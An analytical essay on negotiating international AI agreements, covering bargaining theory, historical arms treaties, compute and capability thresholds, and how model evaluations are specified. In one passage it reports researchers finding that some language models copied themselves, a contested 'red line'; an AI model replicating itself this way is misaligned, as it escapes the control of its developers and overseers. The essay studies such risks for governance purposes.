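One criticism of the veil argument comes from *Magna Carta Club*, a post on the economics blog Bet On It, which argues that most constitutional rules permanently lock in political advantages that some people already have. International agreements can do the same. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which preserved the advantage of the countries that were already ahead.

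### Why long treaties are harder to negotiate

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divided cooperation between states into two stages. States first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, then enforce the one they chose. Earlier theorists had concentrated on enforcement, arguing that states which expect to deal with each other for a long time can sustain an agreement because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepted this but showed that expecting a long relationship also makes states bargain harder, since better terms will benefit them for longer.

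This seems to contradict the veil argument, in which a long-lasting rule is easier to agree on because its effects are harder to predict. An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Two governments can sign either of two texts, which expire on the same fixed date. The first is worth 6 units a year to whichever country leads in AI and 4 to the other. The second reverses those numbers. The government that leads today can accept the second text now, or refuse for a year, get nothing that year, and hope the other side gives in. If the other side doesn't, today's leader accepts the second text after all.

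The table gives the chance of the other side giving in that would make refusal worthwhile.

| Years until the texts expire | Certain to stay ahead | Three in four chance of staying ahead | Even chance of staying ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 5 | Above 50% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 11 | Above 20% | Above 45% | Never worthwhile |
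| 21 | Above 10% | Above 22.5% | Never worthwhile |

With eleven years to run, accepting at once brings the leader 11 × 4 = 44. Refusing brings at least 10 × 4 = 40, plus another 20 if the other side gives in, so refusing is worth as much as accepting if the chance of that is one in five. A government with an even chance of falling behind values both texts at 5 a year, so it has no reason to lose a year bargaining over them. A longer treaty therefore leads to harder bargaining only if the parties think they know who will benefit.

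Fearon's evidence came mostly from trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, they let such deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. By the time of SALT I, the 1972 agreements on strategic arms, satellites had solved much of the problem of checking compliance. The main obstacles were disputes over who would back down on missile defences and which missiles would count.

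These cases can't show that bargaining is generally a bigger obstacle than enforcement. As Fearon pointed out, governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable may never start serious talks, so those failures don't appear in a study of negotiations. Talks also drag on because the subject is complicated, the science is disputed or a government needs time to build support at home.

His argument suggests that leaders could launch the non-binding Call for Control quickly because nobody had much reason to hold out for better wording.

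### What the United States and China can predict

The United States is ahead of China in AI, but not by much. On most public tests, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, put private American investment in AI at $110 billion, and expected Chinese investment in 2025 at $98 billion. (The figures aren't quite comparable, since only the American one is explicitly private.)

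So neither government is fully behind a veil of ignorance. American officials can predict that a limit on the most capable models would restrict American developers first. The United States would also give up more than China, because an equal limit would remove its lead. But a lead of a few months is weak evidence of who will be ahead in ten years, so a reasonable American official should be in the middle column of the table.

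Officials may be more confident than that. Fearon quotes a 1955 memo in which John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Dulles thought the United States could get a better outcome by waiting. If American officials now expect to pull away while Chinese officials expect to catch up, at least one side will be wrong, but both will want to wait.

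In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement holds out longer and gets the terms it prefers. The United States is probably that state. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argued that it needs little from other countries on AI policy because it can regulate its developers at home. The weaker side has another reason for caution. Tingley, a political scientist who built on Fearon's work, studied bargaining in which one side expects to grow stronger and can't credibly promise not to exploit its added strength later. The more the other side cares about the future, the more likely it is to choose conflict now.

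Industry also already depends on frontier models. Companies earn large revenues from them, and both governments treat them as strategic assets. A narrower ban might still come early enough, because no company's business depends on releasing models that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. But a developer may not know whether its next general-purpose model will have that ability, so it could oppose the ban anyway.

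The need for enforcement makes some terms even harder to agree on. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and Fearon found that the arms control talks of that decade were not serious, especially on the American side. Governments made progress in 1963 by banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect for itself. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. An agreement that needs such access faces much the same problem as arms control did in the 1950s.

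The US-China channel for AI incidents avoids most of these problems because either country could suffer the next incident and neither has to open its laboratories. An early agreement on reporting incidents therefore has better prospects than an early limit on capabilities.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even governments that want to commit early have to know what to restrict. David Collingridge described why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission that studied the early motor car and thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

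An AI treaty written in 2018 could have made a similar mistake by covering facial recognition and self-driving cars thoroughly but omitting chatbots with knowledge of virology. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct later. That advice suits rules, which governments can amend, better than models that anyone can download.

Three attempts to regulate a weapon early, or to start early, give some idea of how these arguments work in practice.

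### Balloons, 1899

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments agreed to ban dropping projectiles and explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". The ban was specific about the method of attack, and the words about similar methods extended it to machines that didn't exist yet, but it lasted only five years.

An American delegate, Captain William Crozier, proposed the time limit on the ban on bombing from balloons. He argued that the balloons of the day could not be steered and would kill people at random, whereas later aircraft might hit military targets accurately and shorten wars. The delegates were willing to give up this kind of bombing only temporarily, because it was nearly useless to them then but they could see that it might become useful.

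The 1899 Hague ban on dropping explosives from the air seems to have held for its five years, when there was little temptation to break it. In that time the Wright brothers flew and airships became steerable. The ban had lapsed by the time governments met again in 1907, and fewer agreed to renew it. Britain and the United States signed, but France, Germany, Russia and Japan did not. The new declaration applied only in wars between its parties and stopped applying if a non-party joined in, so it did not bind Germany when German airships bombed British towns in 1915.

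The 1907 text was supposed to last until the end of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force, although every air force ignores it. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, calls such treaties "jurisprudential space junk". Her 2019 essay of that title argues that new technology often makes the treaties written about it obsolete, even though they remain formally in force. The balloon ban fits her description almost perfectly. It is harder to say how often this happens, because a list of failed treaties doesn't show how many others survived.

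### Blinding lasers, 1995

One that survived is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly inhumane weapons. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes, with no prospect of recovery.

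This was early, since few soldiers had portable lasers that could injure eyes and hardly any companies depended on selling them. But it could have been earlier. A Chinese company was already advertising such a laser, and the US Army had its own programme, which the Pentagon cancelled at about the time of the negotiations.

Armed forces have since bought lasers in large numbers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and shoot down drones, all of which the protocol allows. Its ban also does not cover blindness that results incidentally from a legitimate military use of a laser. China, Russia and the United States all joined the protocol, and there is no confirmed case of an army using a purpose-built blinding weapon in battle.

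The protocol's wording helped it last. It defines the prohibited weapons by the effect they are designed to have, which is blindness, so the definition still applies as lasers become more powerful. But the rule has also been easy to follow, because armies have many other ways to stop an enemy soldier and the protocol still allows every kind of laser they were likely to need. A ban on releasing the most capable AI models would require its parties to give up much more.

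The drafters could also distinguish the forbidden device from useful ones by its intended purpose. That test works badly for frontier models, because nobody designs one specifically to help with pathogens, and the knowledge that makes a model dangerous may also make it useful to a hospital.

### Autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without direct human control, before chatbots arrived and well before such weapons were common. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that the issue first came up in a report to the UN Human Rights Council. In 2013 the parties to the same 1980 convention agreed to hold informal expert meetings, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

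The early start hasn't produced a rule. After a review conference in December 2021, diplomats agreed only to keep talking, and Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica* reported that Russia, India and the United States were among those that doubted that a treaty was needed. In 2023 governments told an expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). The group could write down what an agreement might contain, but not decide whether it would be binding.

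The group has also spent a decade arguing about whether the word "lethal" belongs in the name of the weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, Russia, the United States, Israel and Ukraine among the states that want to keep it. Brazil, Mexico, Norway and many others say it is unnecessary, partly because the laws of war don't distinguish between weapons by how deadly they are.

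The talks made some progress in 2026. The group's chair told a UN preparatory meeting that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, though The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement.

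The review conference in November rejected that plan. It agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without promising to make it binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked binding rules.

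These countries are among the leading developers of such weapons, which suggests that they were no longer uncertain about where they would stand. They may never have been uncertain. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012, a year before countries agreed to hold the talks, so American officials already had some idea of what they wanted to keep. Ukraine is a partial exception. It is at war and has strong reason to want better drones, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) counted it among the countries that supported a binding protocol or would accept one.

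Activists say armed drones have already attacked targets on their own in a few conflicts, though WFTV reported that widespread use had not begun. So governments could still agree on a rule before most armies depend on these weapons. Supporters of a rule could also negotiate a treaty without its opponents, as states did with landmines in 1997. But an agreement on frontier models without the United States and China would exclude most of the developers.

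### Waiting for a crisis

Leicht, apparently writing in 2025, concluded that serious agreement before advanced AI arrives is nearly impossible because countries lack common interests. He compared AI to the naval arms race after the First World War, which reasonable arguments failed to stop. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 paused that race once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. He also thought that talks on an early AI deal would fail because governments would keep changing their view of what AI was for, so a negotiation that began with deepfakes and copyright might have to cover weapons by the end.

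Wilkinson and colleagues likewise thought that rapid progress might have to wait for a crisis, but found that many crises lead to little progress. The 2008 financial crash led to new international rules for banks, which they attributed to four conditions: the harm was shared, suitable institutions already existed, people agreed on what had gone wrong, and someone had the authority to act. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 hit computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals, yet it led to very little international governance because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. During Covid-19, governments argued about the origin of the disease and competed for vaccines.

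The AI incidents of summer 2026 were a small test of this theory. Within about four months, which is fast by diplomatic standards, governments had produced the Call for Control, the Paris Call and the US-China channel, but they had not agreed on a test or a common limit on release. The incidents did not cause the kind of shared harm that Wilkinson and colleagues thought most likely to change policy. A worse incident might lead to firmer rules, but it might also lead to a dispute about whose agent was responsible.

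Leicht and the Chatham House paper therefore both recommend preparing terms in advance. Leicht asked for narrow proposals that leaders could adopt separately at a crisis meeting. Wilkinson and colleagues proposed "off-the-shelf" treaties with a fixed scope and agreed core obligations, plus modules that governments could match to the crisis. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limited a group of gases used in refrigeration and had existed in draft for years before governments were ready to sign it. But that draft amended the Montreal Protocol, a successful treaty with established institutions, and AI negotiators have no comparable treaty to amend.

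It is also unclear how governments would agree on core obligations before the crisis that is supposed to make agreement possible. The Chatham House answer is that a draft commits nobody, and enforcement and burden-sharing can wait. Fearon's argument supports the first point, since states bargain less hard over a text that won't bind them. But they may bargain much harder once the text is about to bind them, when they have the least time.

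Other advocates of an AI treaty think it is a mistake to ask for exact terms before talks begin. They believe governments need a clear shared aim and can learn each other's limits by negotiating, just as countries start trade talks without knowing the final tariffs. In 1946 the United States offered a detailed plan for international control of atomic energy and the Soviet Union answered with a different one, but neither came into force. Later nuclear treaties dealt with one part of the problem at a time.

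This is a good reply to people who refuse to negotiate until someone has written the whole treaty, but it doesn't help much if the parties dispute the aim itself, as they have in the autonomous weapons talks. The World Health Assembly's Pandemic Agreement had the same weakness. Wilkinson and colleagues found that its crucial guidance, including on fair access to vaccines, was missing or non-binding, even though the agreement followed a disease that had killed millions of people.

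Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, treated the warnings from AI companies as grounds for urgent legal work now. Not all advocates of waiting agree with them. Leicht's own example of crisis diplomacy going wrong is the Treaty of Versailles, whose drafters sidelined their experts because the public wanted Germany punished. A treaty drafted after an AI cyberattack might be strict about hacking but leave out biology.

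If a draft agreement sets the score that counts as failing an evaluation, that score can also go out of date before the draft is used. But a clause specifying which inspectors may enter a laboratory after an incident would probably still be usable.

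## Compute limits and capability thresholds as triggers

Inspectors can't enter a laboratory or compare a model with a failing score until a trigger has brought that model under the agreement. The trigger also has to come before the duty needs to begin. For example, if a developer must protect a model from theft during training, the trigger can't be the result of a test on the finished model.

A trigger can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one, and how much each mistake matters depends on the duty. If developers only have to send a government a short report, catching fifty harmless models matters little. If they have to stop training, every harmless model caught is a real loss, and developers will fight over where the line is.

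### Why governments count operations

Most proposals for AI treaties use a compute threshold, according to a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), *International Agreements on AI Safety*. One attraction is that a developer can work out a model's training compute in advance. For most language models, that compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer has to plan both quantities before training starts, because they determine how many chips it needs and for how long.

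Outsiders can check to some extent how much compute a developer uses for training, since a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories make. The alternatives, the quality of the training data and of the model's design, are harder to measure because there is no agreed measure for either.

Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. But these "laws" only describe past data, so supporters of compute thresholds present them as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination but doesn't establish that they are dangerous.

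The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. A developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties, and may also change the threshold.

The American figure was ten times higher. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Trump rescinded that order less than fifteen months later, in January 2025, as Government Technology's *Trump Executive Order Aims to Position U.S. as AI Leader* reported. Better algorithms played no part in the threshold's end. Two bills introduced in Congress in September 2026 would pause advanced AI development. The Standard's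 *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would apply at 10²⁵ operations and above, and that a new AI secretary would adjust the figure every year.

Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues list values of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. This wide spread suggests that the proposers disagree about what the threshold is for, or that none of them knows where the danger begins.

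### The MIRI draft

The most detailed compute thresholds come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers want to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

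They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they thought that setting it too high could be disastrous. Their ban would have ruled out training some existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones on that scale.

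MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* turns the proposal into treaty clauses. It requires owners to declare any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, and to put it under monitoring. The draft warns readers to treat many of the numbers "only as guesses" and says a real treaty would probably leave such details out of the main text.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a secret cluster just small enough to escape declaration couldn't break the ban in any useful time. But it would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, so monitoring smaller runs would depend much more on honest reporting.

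### How a number goes out of date

Better algorithms and better training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that needs *F* operations today will need *F*/*r*ᵗ operations after *t* years. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁵ operations now. Two years later it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ if methods improve threefold a year, 2.8 × 10²³ if they improve sixfold, and 3.9 × 10²² if they improve sixteenfold. The model would fall below the EU's threshold in all three cases, and would exceed the threshold for MIRI's ban only in the threefold case.

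Estimates of *r* vary widely. The usual figure is about 3, from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks onto a single scale, then estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score on that scale fell. Their central estimate was about 6, but their estimates ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models they used to measure the effect of extra compute.

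The highest estimates of algorithmic progress come from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It tracked which models from 2023 to 2025 reached each level of a public index with the least training compute, and found a median improvement of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. One commenter on the LessWrong version thought it overestimated real progress but that threefold was too low. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated about 1.6-fold with data and model size held fixed.

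Anson Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The error bars in the studies he collected ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, mostly because companies rarely publish their training compute and tests become too easy within a year or two. His best guess was tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold.

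The last column of the table shows how long it takes before a capability that now needs 10²⁵ operations needs only 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft.

| Annual improvement | Source of the figure | Operations needed after two years | Months to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 59 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 study | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 |
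| 10-fold | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 |
| 16-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 3.9 × 10²² | 10 |
| 60-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 7 |

These studies measure somewhat different things. For a treaty, the useful figure is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, whatever the method. One such method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the original's training compute. Gundlach's estimate leaves out gains from better data, so it is probably too low for this purpose. The sixteenfold and sixtyfold estimates rest on a few years of test scores, which developers can improve by training for the tests. A drafter might reasonably plan for a rate between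 threefold and tenfold and prepare for a higher one.

A limit may go out of date more slowly than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, governments that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the efficiency gains. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so applying the result to frontier models requires a huge extrapolation. Better data may also help small runs as much as large ones.

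MIRI's researchers don't rely on this, and their draft would also restrict research into better training methods. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rated algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and suggested that governments might have to interview researchers regularly about their work. The example of the secret cluster shows the reason for such an intrusive measure. If algorithms improved sixfold each year, a capability that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need 2.8 × 10²² after two years. Sixteen H100s could then reach it in about six weeks instead of four years.

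### Computation after training

A single figure for training compute also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After the main stage of training, developers improve a model with further training, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should count the compute used in this post-training.

The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training and applies it to any further training of models that existed before the treaty. Without that extension to existing models, a developer could legally add almost 10²⁴ operations of training to a model that already exceeded the ban's threshold.

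Computation during use is harder to deal with. Many recent models give better answers when they work on a problem longer. One customer might let a model spend a minute looking for a weakness in a power company's network, while another runs a thousand copies of it for a week. Training compute is the same in both cases, but the second customer is much more likely to find a way in. Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, as one would expect if more of the gains were coming from elsewhere.

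Governments could monitor this computation too, but they would have to watch users as well as developers. Barnett noted that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on just a few. But if a model is dangerous only when it runs on a very large scale, its users may need a large cluster of the kind a treaty would already monitor.

### When the number catches too many models

Developers keep training larger models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025 the research group Epoch had counted more than 30 such models, according to Longterm Wiki. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply that compute roughly 3,000 times by 2030.

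Whether 30 models above the threshold are too many depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to mark a level of capability that worries governments, the later models belong above it, because they are generally at least as capable as the earlier ones. If it is meant to identify the few models at the frontier, it no longer does, and a government institute with enough staff to examine five models a year would have to choose among dozens, some of them long surpassed.

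These two purposes require the trigger to move in opposite directions. Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁵ operations and produces a model just dangerous enough to need testing. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a trigger that tracks them has to rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶ in two years. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a trigger that tracks the same dangerous capability has to fall to 2.8 × 10²³ over the same period, about 900 times lower. A secretary who adjusted the figure annually, as the House bill provides, would first have to decide whether it should track dangerous models or large ones.

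### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability threshold avoids much of this trouble. If a duty applies to any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it applies however little compute the developer used, and regardless of whether the ability came from better data, distillation or running the model for longer. The duty would not apply to a large model that is good only at forecasting the weather.

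Capability thresholds are hard to use as triggers because governments must first agree on a test for whether a model has crossed one. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) describes how, in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it. If a treaty had required a developer to stop once its model crossed that line, each side in a dispute could have cited a competent laboratory.

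A capability threshold can fail because of its wording as well as its test. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups to create and use such weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met this threshold "under a very literal reading", but said that the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but it was free to change a rule it had to obey. Under a treaty, the other parties would want a say in such a change.

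An overall capability score, such as Ho and colleagues' scale, could also serve as a trigger, and it would not require agreement on what counts as help with a weapon. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on that scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the leading developers would cross any threshold within about four months of one another, so no government would be singling out one company. But the score averages many subjects, and a model with mediocre results in coding and mathematics could still be dangerously capable in virology.

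Some capability definitions cannot be tested safely. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and the definitions in the congressional bills also include AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The MIRI draft avoids the need for a test by assuming that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so in practice the trigger is the compute limit rather than the capability.

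A capability threshold also usually triggers duties later than a compute limit does. Developers can test a model partway through training, but they can't be sure what it will do until they have built it, and by then someone can steal or copy it.

### From a list of diseases to four questions

Drafters who choose a capability threshold still have to say which capabilities count. They can list them, as the Paris Call did with cyberattacks and weapons, or they can set criteria broad enough to cover dangers nobody has thought of. Governments have tried both in the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO).

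The 1969 International Health Regulations covered six diseases, which governments had cut to cholera, plague and yellow fever by 1981. A health ministry could quickly check whether a disease was on the list, but it had no duty to report any other. When an unfamiliar pneumonia appeared in southern China in November 2002, the regulations did not require China to tell WHO, and China reported the outbreak in February 2003, after WHO had asked. The disease, SARS, infected about 8,000 people and killed nearly 800. Governments already knew the list was too short and had called for a revision in 1995, but they didn't finish it until 2005.

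Under the 2005 version, officials answer four questions about an event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that it will lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

Countries that answer yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The drafters also listed four diseases that countries must always report, without going through the questions: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and new types of human influenza.

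The questions did extend the regulations to dangers that a list would have missed. In October 2015 Brazil reported an unusual rise in babies born with small heads, which the old regulations would not have required it to report. Researchers later linked the rise to the Zika virus, which most doctors had considered mild, and WHO declared an emergency in February 2016.

The drawback was that officials agreed less about which events to report. Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, gave ten invented events to the national officials responsible for reporting. Typically about 80 per cent of the officials agreed with an expert panel when it thought that a country should report an event, but only about half agreed when it thought that the country need not. In this exercise, the questions therefore produced more false alarms than missed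 outbreaks. In practice, though, a government may have reasons not to report an outbreak. WHO first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a city website.

Deciding what counts as an international emergency has caused longer delays. WHO's director-general makes that decision under a separate, vaguer test, after hearing from a committee. Guinea's Ebola outbreak became known in March 2014, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. In January 2020 the committee on Covid-19 split, and a week passed before the declaration. In July 2022 most members of the committee on mpox opposed a declaration, but the director-general made one anyway.

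An AI agreement could copy the combination of a short list and a few questions. The list might include helping a novice make a pathogen. For any other ability, a developer might have to ask whether it could cause serious harm, whether it was unexpected, whether the harm could cross borders and whether others could easily copy the model. If the answer to any two questions was yes, the developer would have to notify its government within a day. This hypothetical procedure would produce false alarms, so it suits a duty to report much better than a duty to stop.

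### A definition that covers everything

Criteria can also be too broad to distinguish some AI systems from others. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. For now, the order defines super intelligence as whatever an existing statute covers as artificial intelligence (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*).

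That statute, available on the government website govinfo, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An email spam filter would qualify. If a treaty used this definition and required safety tests for superintelligence, its parties would have to either test spam filters or decide case by case which systems they had meant.

Bello argued that if every AI system already counts as superintelligent, the word can no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. An agreement can define its own terms, so the American usage doesn't prevent a clear trigger. But under the order's definition, an AI system misfiling an email could count as one of the "SI incidents" that the US-China channel is meant to handle, a term that is itself undefined.

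The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can change the statute and that the order doesn't say whether the public will see the proposal.

### Combining the triggers

The evidence favours using compute thresholds to trigger lighter duties that begin early, and capability thresholds to trigger heavier ones. Above a fairly low compute threshold, developers would report a training run before it began, protect the model against theft and run the agreed tests. A government could delay or forbid release only if the model crossed a capability threshold. A mistake in the compute figure would then usually lead to some paperwork and testing for a developer, rather than a delayed or forbidden release.

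A low compute threshold also lasts longer. Suppose governments set the reporting line at one hundredth of the compute they think a dangerous model now needs. If methods improve sixfold a year, that model stays above the line for just over two and a half years, slightly longer than the 2.25 years the invented precise rule had to last to break even. At tenfold it stays there for two years, and at sixteenfold for about 20 months. But a low threshold also covers more universities and small companies, so the reports would have to be short.

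Distilled models could still fall below the compute threshold. An agreement would therefore also need to require developers to report any model that met criteria like those in the health regulations, however little compute it used. The EU has a similar power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP, but this depends on officials noticing the model, and the developer is usually the first to know what a model can do.

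Barnett would object that a capability test comes too late. He argued that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because once such a model exists, no state can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. If he is right, the compute limit itself has to serve as the ban. Governments that wanted such a ban would have to lower the limit tenfold about every two years if training methods became three times as efficient each year, or every ten months if they became sixteen times as efficient, unless they also restricted the research behind those improvements.

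## Which parts of an evaluation standard can be fixed in advance

Any model covered by an agreement has to be tested, and that duty involves at least seven decisions: when the test happens, who runs it, what access the testers get, how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities (elicitation), which tasks they set, how they score the answers, and what result counts as crossing the threshold.

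The two governments' virology clause settles five of the seven parts. The table gives a rough judgement of how long each part could stay useful in a treaty.

| Part | What the virology clause says | How long the wording could last |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before release | Indefinitely, though release may be too late |
| Tester | A government institute | Indefinitely |
| Access | Refusals switched off | Years, if the wording is general |
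| Elicitation | Nothing | Years as a general duty, months as a list of techniques |
| Tasks | An agreed set of virology questions | About a year |
| Scoring | Nothing | Years for rules on reporting, months for exact settings |
| Line | The average virologist's score | As long as the score still says something about danger |

The lack of rules on elicitation and scoring is a serious problem, because changing either the elicitation or the scoring can move a model across the threshold.

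### Timing, tester and access

The timing of tests is easy to fix early because it can be tied to events that don't depend on a model's capabilities. Every model has a first use, and most have a release. Testing before release is already familiar in both leading countries. According to GCSP's article, Shanghai AI Lab, working with an organisation called Concordia, requires it for extreme risks. But the incidents of summer 2026 began before release. An agreement could also require tests at other times, for example when employees first let a model act as an agent on the company's own systems, and when a model is trained further after release.

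Governments can also set rules now for the tester's independence. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that this review would check only for confidential material, and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opens with a similar notice.

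A treaty could let the developer redact trade secrets and leave the evaluator to decide what to publish about risk. That rule would work equally well for a much more capable model.

Access is a little harder to specify in advance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), the model's raw reasoning text and answers to a risk questionnaire. METR used the model through an online interface, so OpenAI did not have to hand over the weights. Chinese developers might accept this kind of access more readily than an inspection of the weights.

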